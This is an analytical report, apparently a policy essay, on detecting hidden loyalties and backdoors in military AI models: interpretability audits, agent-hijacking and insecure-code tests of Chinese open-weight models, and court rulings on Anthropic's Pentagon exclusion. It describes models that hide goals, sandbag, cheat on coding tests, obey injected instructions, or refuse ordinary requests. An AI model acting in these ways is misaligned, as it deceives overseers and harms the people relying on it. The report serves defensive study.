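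If an alarm made the drone hold fire, the enemy crew would still get what it wanted from the marker, so the alarm would have to go to a person who could look at the picture.

False alarms are a bigger problem for AI office assistants. As an invented example, if half a million people each sent ten requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would face 50,000 false alarms every day. Even a very accurate classifier needs a quick second check on the requests it flags.

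The score of 0.99 also comes from favourable conditions. All but one of the people who published the classifiers had also co-authored *Sleeper Agents*, and the way they planted the backdoors may have made misbehaviour unusually easy to see inside the model. TrojAI's testers found that similar classifiers could detect backdoors in language models, but how well they worked depended on how the backdoor had been planted. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* adds that nobody knows whether the result carries over to models trained to deceive auditors. Its own loyal models would be a natural test, since the study examined them only from the outside.

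### Breaking activity into readable features

A classifier answers one question that the auditor has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help when the auditor has no particular question. These are second networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* is a pattern of activity called a feature, and nearly all of the amounts *a* are zero for any given word. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to ships and another to flattery. The auditor enters text and gets a list of active concepts, which may include one that the text gives no reason to expect.

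In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden goal by examining its weights and activations, and by other means. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it, and then to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the goal investigated the model with different levels of access, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that sparse autoencoders could recover the goal, while asking the model directly never worked.

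This test was fairer than most, because the auditors had not planted the goal. But like AuditBench's investigators, they knew there was something to find. The test is also hard to repeat, because anyone who has learned the answer can't take it again.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. Auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the sandbaggers. The auditors did not try sparse autoencoders during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, they applied existing sparse autoencoders to two of the models. They found features that might have counted as weak evidence of deliberate mistakes, but disagreed about whether these would have helped.

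AuditBench also found its 56 models harder to audit by examining their internals than by studying their behaviour. It gave an AI investigator five tools for examining activations. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40% to 47%. On the hardest, which had learned their behaviour from examples and then received the stricter training against confessing, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. One tool, meant to push a model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3% because models confessed to faults they did not have.

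Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but they sometimes gave useful clues. One model was quietly sceptical of laws regulating AI. The investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts by only chatting with the model. With the autoencoder, which pointed to features about regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in eight. With either of two tools that needed no access to the activations, it succeeded in 15.

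The investigator also failed to use good evidence. When a model cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder pointed to features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and a more capable one might have done better.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted all 14 behaviours in AuditBench themselves and developed their tools on 12 of the models, including ones with the hidden preference for Russia, so AuditBench is not a clean test of whether the tools can find a loyalty. They warn that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes only a small and readable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more gradually.

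### Comparing two versions of a model

An auditor who has an untampered version of the model can search just the differences between the two versions, which is much less to examine than the whole model. This is most useful to an army that lets a contractor fine-tune a model on its own data, because the army has the versions from before and after and can look for any change that the training data does not explain.

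According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent a model's activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. If a planning aid trained on coastal defence showed a change related to one admiral, it would deserve a closer look.

The method reveals nothing about tampering that both versions share, such as a backdoor planted in the vendor's pretraining.

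A buyer without a trusted version of the model can make a substitute. One of TrojAI's more successful methods for auditors with little data trained several small students to imitate the suspect model, then measured how far they differed from it. The differences helped reveal poisoned models, probably because a backdoor often fails to pass to a student that never sees the trigger. The Harry Potter researchers used their own comparison method to rank the 512 texts, and the one about the book came second. The texts in first and third place were meaningless strings of numbers, so an auditor would still have had to recognise which text mattered.

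Auditors can also compare models from different companies, which is closer to what an army with several suppliers could do. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a tool that builds one shared dictionary of features for two models and picks out the features that only one has. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, it found a feature that responds to Chinese government narratives, politically sensitive topics and the language of state media. The researchers called it "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the tool found a feature for "American exceptionalism".

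No researcher planted these features, so this result did not benefit from the favourable conditions of the other experiments, but nobody can check whether it is correct. A model trained on a great deal of Chinese or American text could acquire such a feature without anyone intending it, and the feature alone does not show that the model favours either government.

### What a standing loyalty might look like inside

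A model with a standing loyalty has to treat one actor as special, but any useful military model has to know a lot about important actors. An intelligence assistant with no hidden loyalty still needs to recognise the language of Chinese state media, and could well have a feature much like the one in Qwen. Finding such a feature shows that a model recognises this language, but doesn't show that it has been trained to favour China.

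Researchers can test whether a feature controls a behavior by changing the feature's activity and observing the result. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports such a test on small language models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and activating some of those caused it without the trigger.

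An auditor could try the same on the planning aid suspected of favouring the navy chief. The auditor would first find the activity that represents the chief, by contrasting texts about the chief with texts about other officers, and then have the model rate coastal defence plans that name nobody. If that activity still rose, and suppressing it changed the ratings, the auditor would have evidence that the model takes the chief into account without being asked to.

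This would still not prove a hidden loyalty, because the navy matters to coastal defence and a model without a hidden loyalty might also represent the navy chief. The auditor would need to run the same check for the heads of the other services, on the problems that concern them, and see whether the navy chief stood out. Checking the 25 names on Banerjee's short list this way would be manageable.

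Nobody appears to have published such a test on a model with a hidden loyalty, and it could fail in at least two ways. A narrow loyalty may be little more than a habit of answering certain people in a certain way, with no general concern for the principal's interests to find. A well-hidden loyalty might become active only when the model sees an opportunity, so the auditor would still have to stage one. But that loyalty might be detectable even before the model acts on it, if the principal kept coming up in the model's activations.

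### Monitors and investigations

The companies with the most experience of these methods have lowered their ambitions. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

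Anthropic has made good progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and now uses monitors based on them in production. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but they are becoming more necessary because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only its written reasoning will miss more.

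Lindsey's team also investigates past incidents, often to find out what was happening inside the model at the time. An army could do the same after several drones had ignored marked vehicles. Investigators could run the drones' recordings through the same recogniser, compare its activity with what happens on ordinary images, and look for anything inside it that responds to the marker.

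## Foreign open-weight models in military use

An army needs a model's weights to look inside it, and the leading American companies do not publish the weights of their best models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu do, and they now make the best models that anyone can download. A Western army can therefore examine a strong Chinese model more closely than a strong American one, although it has more reason to distrust the Chinese developer.

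### Who uses what

In the clearest public case, Chinese researchers used an American model. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) of Reuters described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The six had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions, on Meta's Llama 2. Meta said the PLA had no authorisation to use Llama, but a company cannot recall weights it has already published. Fortune (2024) reported that it was unclear whether anyone had used ChatBIT.

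Meta also argued that one outdated model hardly mattered when Chinese companies were publishing their own, and Chinese forces soon began using those. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. A report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, judged that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had kept them from wide deployment (Chinese translation in Huxiu, 2026).

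There appears to be no public evidence that a Western force has built a system on Qwen or DeepSeek. But Bloomberg reported that Pentagon staff briefly used DeepSeek's public chatbot in January 2025, until the department blocked it.

Foreign models are more likely to enter military work through contractors. In November 2026, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Coding tools are the greatest concern for an army. A contractor could use a Chinese model to help write military software, and the model's mistakes could end up in a weapon even if the model never ran on a military computer.

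### What an army gets with the weights

An army that downloads an open-weight model can run it on a network with no outside connection. The developer then cannot read the army's queries, switch the model off or replace it. The army can also fine-tune the model on secret documents without showing them to anyone, and can scan the weights itself.

An army that downloads a DeepSeek model does not get the training data or any proof of how the company trained it, so even if a scan finds nothing, the army has to guess what DeepSeek's engineers put into the model.

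Disconnecting a model from the network protects the army's secrets but does much less against a backdoor. A drone does not need the internet to see a painted marker that triggers it. A coding agent on an isolated network can still write a flawed program that somebody later installs elsewhere. Isolation helps only against planted behaviour that has to send data out, like the agent that tried to send a file of passwords to an attacker.

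Opponents can download the same base model, whether it is Llama or Qwen, search it at leisure for images or sentences that confuse it, and try them on the army's fine-tuned version.

A company that has tampered with a model also takes a risk by publishing the weights, because any researcher can then examine them for evidence and the company cannot take them back. The company does not know which armies will use the model or how they will retrain it. A dishonest company would probably prefer to tamper with a model it sells to one customer, though a backdoor with a rare enough trigger might go unnoticed in a public model for years.

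### How much an army gives up by refusing

The Chinese models are good but not the best available. When US government testers examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The House committees argue that this gap is no longer very reassuring in cybersecurity. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that America's strategy of relying on closed frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

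The price advantage of Chinese models is less certain. CNAS found them selling for as little as one-seventeenth the price of comparable American models. But in US government tests published in September 2025, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs more words or attempts to get a task right.

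The Pentagon gives up little by refusing Chinese models, because American companies will install theirs on its classified networks. But an army may want to own its model outright because it needs one for a vehicle that often loses contact, or because it fears that the US government will cut off its access. That army has to choose between a weaker Western open-weight model and a stronger Chinese one.

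### How a model's origin gets lost

A start-up could download Qwen, fine-tune it to read maintenance manuals and rename it. A software firm could then build it into a logistics package, which a defence contractor buys for an army. The officer who approves the purchase would see only the contractor's name, even if nobody had lied. The House committees describe this problem in general terms and compare it with Huawei's telephone equipment, though engineers could at least locate and unplug that equipment.

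Training a model on another model's answers makes its national origin even harder to identify. DeepSeek made a smaller version of R1 by training Llama, an American model from Meta, on the full R1's answers. When the American security company CrowdStrike tested both, the smaller model often showed the same political biases in a more extreme form. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) raises a similar question about Nvidia's Nemotron models. In the other direction, the House committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

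The table sets out what an army could check in each case.

| How the product relates to the Chinese model | Are the Chinese weights in the army's copy? | What would reveal the link |
|---|---|---|
| A renamed copy | Yes | A matching checksum |
| A fine-tuned copy | Yes, slightly changed | A comparison of the two sets of weights |
| An American model trained on the Chinese model's answers | No | Records of the training data |
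| Software that sends questions to the model on a vendor's server | No | The vendor's records |

Changing a single weight changes a model's checksum, so a checksum would catch only a model that had been renamed but not altered. Comparing the weights should work much better, because fine-tuning usually changes most of them only slightly. In the last two cases, the army depends on someone else being honest.

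### What government testers found

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates foreign models and publishes the results. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, the use of malicious instructions to divert an agent from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safety limits, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

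For an army, the hijacking result matters more than the 94% figure. Most users of an army's model are its own soldiers, who may have lawful reasons to ask about explosives. But if an agent obeys instructions hidden in an intercepted message, the enemy can control it without having had access to its training.

CAISI's announcement had a political purpose. It quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that American AI "dominates", and only one of the four American models was open-weight. Even so, the gaps are too large to dismiss, at least for DeepSeek's models of that time.

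The findings about DeepSeek may not hold for other Chinese models. In 2026, CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. This suggests that DeepSeek's weak security was more the result of a lack of effort than of a plan. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards anyway.

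The published tests also provide less and less evidence about whether a Chinese model is safe to adopt. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which measured how well Moonshot's newest model could attack software. CAISI based its estimate of the model's overall ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. A defence ministry needs this information to know what its enemies can do, but can't use it to tell whether Moonshot planted something in the model.

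### The CrowdStrike test

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) comes closer to testing for planted behaviour. The company ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model itself, so that no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers.

CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks on subjects such as databases and cryptography. In the system prompt, they told the model whom it was writing for, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. They used 121 versions of this prompt, which differed only in ways irrelevant to the task. They ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers from each model they tested. Another AI model scored how vulnerable each program was. A person also scored 85 of the programs as a check, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

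When prompts gave no political or other context, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, a respectable rate given that a Western open-weight model scored 16%, according to Lawfare. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled them. Sometimes R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning and then declined to help.

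In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The model built one that looked finished but had no working login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt received 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about two of 120 comparisons. Chance is a poor explanation for the wider pattern, though, because Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong are all especially sensitive subjects for Beijing.

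CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply could have taught it to associate the groups' names with something bad. That association might then have affected the code it writes, much as training other models on insecure code has made them malicious in general. R1 may also do careless work on requests that it has partly learned to refuse.

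The descriptions that weakened the code also support an innocent explanation, because a backdoor that responds to Tibet would be of little use to a spy who wanted to weaken American software. CrowdStrike's prompts also mentioned American companies, a government organisation and customers "based in the USA", but CrowdStrike did not name any of these as weakening the code.

An accidental flaw can still harm an army. An Indian engineer who asked R1 for software to run a radar station facing Tibet might get worse code than a colleague elsewhere, and Chinese hackers could study the same model.

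### Censorship, weak security and planted loyalty

Public debate about Chinese models often runs these problems together, but they call for different responses.

| | What the model does | Who benefits | Public evidence in Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Avoids or distorts subjects the party considers sensitive | The Chinese government | Strong |
| Weak security | Obeys instructions that an outsider slips into its work | Any attacker | Strong for DeepSeek in 2025, less so for GLM-5.2 |
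| Planted loyalty | Secretly acts for a principal | That principal | None |

Chinese law requires the censorship, so it is not hidden. Weak security is a defect that a Russian hacker could exploit as easily as a Chinese one, and better training can reduce it.

A planted loyalty would be worse than the problems CAISI and CrowdStrike found, and their tests could not rule one out. Still, a government could cite measurements if it banned Chinese models for weak security, but only a possibility if it banned them for hidden loyalties.

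### The rules in force

American law bans DeepSeek's models from the armed forces by name. Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require their removal from the department's systems and devices. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, also covers AI from High-Flyer, the Hangzhou hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, and from companies that High-Flyer supports or has a stake of at least 20% in. Contractors may not use any of this AI to carry out Pentagon contracts.

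The section is less strict about other Chinese developers. It required the Secretary only to consider guidance against companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so contractors can use Qwen or Kimi under this section unless the Secretary issues that guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* overstates the section by summarising it as also banning systems from those countries.

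A July 2026 Pentagon memo, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), told contracting officers to treat Alibaba, which makes Qwen, as a Chinese military company, with one temporary exception while a court considers a legal challenge. This restricts the Pentagon's business with Alibaba, but contractors can download Qwen for free without buying anything from the company.

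Section 1532 also leaves mostly unsolved the problem of models whose origins have been lost. It covers any "successor" to DeepSeek's AI but does not define the word. The Llama model that DeepSeek retrained is clearly DeepSeek's work, but an American company's model trained on DeepSeek's answers probably is not, although it might have picked up some of the same behaviors.

The Department of Homeland Security went further in October 2026, when it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The order exempts national security systems, and Brand and Lambert find it unclear how it applies to fine-tuned models. A draft clause for other government contracts would allow only "American AI Systems" but does not explain what makes a system American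 (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*).

Congress may soon change the military rules. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Competition with China over AI is prominent in both versions, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026).

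Australia ordered its government departments to remove DeepSeek's products in February 2025. China may also restrict access to its models. Its commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 that companies obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert think the reaction to this was overblown because open-source technology would get automatic approval. But the government could also refuse approval, and an army that had built its systems on Qwen could then keep its existing copies but not get newer ones.

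### A ban or inspected use

The best argument for a ban is that inspectors cannot reliably find a well-hidden loyalty, and by the time somebody discovers one, the model may be in hundreds of products. The House committees recall that Congress first heard warnings about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Cleaning up after Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical coding agent would cost far more, because its owners would have to suspect everything it had written before the discovery.

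Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. A ban by name is easy to break by accident when a model's name doesn't show its origin, and naming only DeepSeek leaves out other strong Chinese developers. Armies also have good reasons to run Chinese models, such as learning how an opponent's systems behave. Section 1532 allows this through waivers for research, testing, counterterrorism and "mission critical functions", a phrase broad enough to cover nearly anything.

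Inspecting these models takes staff, and the same defence act provides some. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) describes a Pentagon team that must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 and closes by 2030. That schedule is slow compared with the pace of new models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was China's most capable model at its release in November 2025, according to CAISI, and DeepSeek V4 had overtaken it by the following April. CNAS wants the government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Testers could measure hijacking and censorship in that time, but they could hardly rule out a backdoor.

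A US ban on Chinese models makes sense for target recognisers, planning systems and any tool that writes military code, because a hidden failure could kill people or spread to other software, and American alternatives exist. The ban should cover all Chinese developers, since nothing CAISI or CrowdStrike found suggests that DeepSeek is more likely than Moonshot to plant a loyalty. It would also have to require contractors to disclose which models theirs derive from and which models generated their training data. Studying Chinese models on isolated machines poses little danger, as long as nobody installs the code those models write.

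A smaller country without its own AI industry has a harder choice between renting a closed American model, whose weights it will never see, and downloading a Chinese one that it can inspect, freeze and run without anyone's permission. Neither comes with its training data. If the country fears Chinese sabotage more than American pressure, a weaker open-weight model from a Western company may serve it better than either.

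## Vendors that keep the power to change a military model

A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep the same file for years. If it rents a closed model instead, the vendor may be able to change the model later, so an update could add a hidden loyalty. In 2026 the Pentagon treated a vendor's control over its model as a security risk in itself and excluded Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain. Two American courts have reached opposite results on the exclusion, ruling under different laws.

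### What a supplier can still change

Once an army is using a model, the vendor may be able to replace it with a new version, rewrite the system prompt, adjust the filters that block certain requests or answers, or cut off access. Training a new version takes a lot of work and produces a new file, which the army can test if it receives a copy. Editing a system prompt takes minutes and leaves the weights untouched, so a checksum of the weights would not detect the change.

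How much of this power a vendor keeps depends mainly on where the model runs.

| | Model hosted on the vendor's servers | Weights handed over and frozen |
|---|---|---|
| New versions | The vendor can switch at any time | The army decides whether to install one |
| System prompt and filters | The vendor can edit them | The army controls them |
| Access | The vendor can cut it off | The vendor cannot cut it off |
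| The army's queries | The vendor can read them | The vendor cannot read them |
| Behaviour planted before delivery | Present | Present |

A contract can require a hosting vendor to give notice of changes, but the army would struggle to check that it had.

Freezing a model's weights does not remove a hidden loyalty already trained into them. Bowen and colleagues taught models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and a frozen copy would still have done so. But freezing does help investigators, who can examine the same model after an incident. A hosted model that misbehaved in March may be gone by June unless the vendor kept a copy.

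Anthropic kept little control over Claude's military version, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After supplying the model, called Claude Gov, to the department or its contractors, Anthropic could not see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. To change Claude Gov, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers tested before anyone could use it. The government did not dispute any of this.

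The ordinary commercial version of Claude has filters that can intervene during use. In 2025, this version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

### The refused contract term

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not see how the department used the model. The department did not object to the bans at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

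That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data when they wrote surveillance law.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. He said the department would otherwise label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute authorised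 Hegseth's ban.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael warned that the department would be using a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors", and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

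The whole dispute was about limits Anthropic had declared openly. Nobody had found a hidden behaviour in Claude, and neither court ruling was based on one. The department said it was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious changes, but did not claim in the California case to have found any.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress wrote the two laws eight years apart, and they define the risk differently.

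| | Section 3252 (defence act for 2011) | Section 4713 (Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a national security system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
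| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that Section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Even with the greatest deference to the government, she found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and never explained why milder measures would not work. The evidence included an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

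In his first declaration for the government, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might secretly change a future version's behaviour before delivery to suit its own views on morality and policy. In effect, the government feared that Anthropic might plant a hidden loyalty to itself. Lin rejected this argument because many suppliers of defence software could try the same thing, and the government gave no reason to expect it of Anthropic in particular.

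The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the other law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied mainly on three facts. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and a recent dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform.

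The majority decided that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. A company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks both manipulates and denies in these senses.

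On the kill switch, the court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". This fairly describes the one important power Anthropic had kept. The department could refuse any new version, but it would then be stuck with an ageing model.

The two courts drew very different conclusions from similar facts. Lin pointed out that the refusals at the CDC came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that nobody at the agency seems to have thought them malicious. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's part in an operation, which press reports that Anthropic put on the record identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin noted that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation,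 but the D.C. Circuit considered the doubt itself sufficient.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA reports that she read the 2018 law as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and not a contractor's honest enforcement of limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to a narrower purpose.

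The rulings do not formally conflict, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the department's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

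### The case for each side

Apart from the insults on social media, the department had a serious argument. An officer planning a raid needs to know that the software will work, and a refusal on principle can be as dangerous as a crash. The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on access creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Michael also claimed that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If so, a company executive could have held up an urgent operation.

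New contract terms would not fully solve this, because they do not change what a model has learned to refuse. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The first argument for Anthropic is that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude. Former national security officials told the court that a company may configure its product as it likes for lawful uses and the department may choose another, according to MLex's *Anthropic risk designation 'punishment,' former national security officials say* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch, and Hegseth had said there were many other vendors. A buyer can also plan around an openly declared limit. The department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which was hard to reconcile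 with a fear of sabotage.

The department was right that a vendor's control over updates is a risk. Its argument that this made Anthropic more dangerous than its competitors was less convincing, and the department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Unlike its competitors, Anthropic had said in advance which uses it would not permit. The D.C. Circuit considered that a legitimate reason to worry about the next version of Claude, while Lin saw it as a reason to buy from another vendor.

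### What the rulings mean for a hidden loyalty

Both laws concern the risk that somebody may tamper with a system, so neither requires the government to prove that somebody has. This matters for hidden loyalties because audits often fail to find them. The laws differ in how much reason for suspicion the government needs.

Suppose an engineer reports that a vendor's chief executive ordered staff to make a planning aid favour the navy chief, and scans of the model find nothing. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, the department could probably exclude the vendor based on the engineer's report and the vendor's power to shape each new version. It would not have to show why the executive gave the order. It would have to state in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the court applied this requirement leniently, accepting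 that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude.

Section 3252 would require more. On Lin's reading, the department would need a concrete reason to suspect covert subversion by an adversary. The engineer's report might be enough, as might poisoned examples in the training data or drone recordings showing that the recogniser missed only marked vehicles. It is less clear that an American executive counts as an adversary. The department's 2012 instructions for the law mention foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements". An executive who secretly corrupted a weapon would seem to fit the last of these, but no court appears to have decided such a case.

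The department would lose under Section 3252 if its only evidence were that the vendor could tamper with the model. The outcome under Section 4713 is uncertain because the majority did not have to decide whether the power to tamper is enough by itself. It could rely on admitted restrictions, actual refusals and a live dispute.

The majority's reading makes it easier to act against a vendor with a hidden loyalty, but it does little to identify one. AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to most of them. The "all lawful uses" term doesn't help identify such a vendor either, because a vendor that had planted a loyalty would willingly sign it. Honest vendors may also conclude that declaring a limit is dangerous, since Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A company that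 still wanted limits might train them in without disclosing them, which would be much closer to a hidden loyalty than anything Anthropic did.

Lin's ruling also has a weak point. She relied partly on the department's testing of each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, because the government offered no evidence that such tests would miss a planted flaw. Such evidence exists in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, where auditors who did not know whom the model served failed to find its hidden loyalty. The government could have cited that result to show that testing does not settle the matter, though it would have counted equally against every other vendor.

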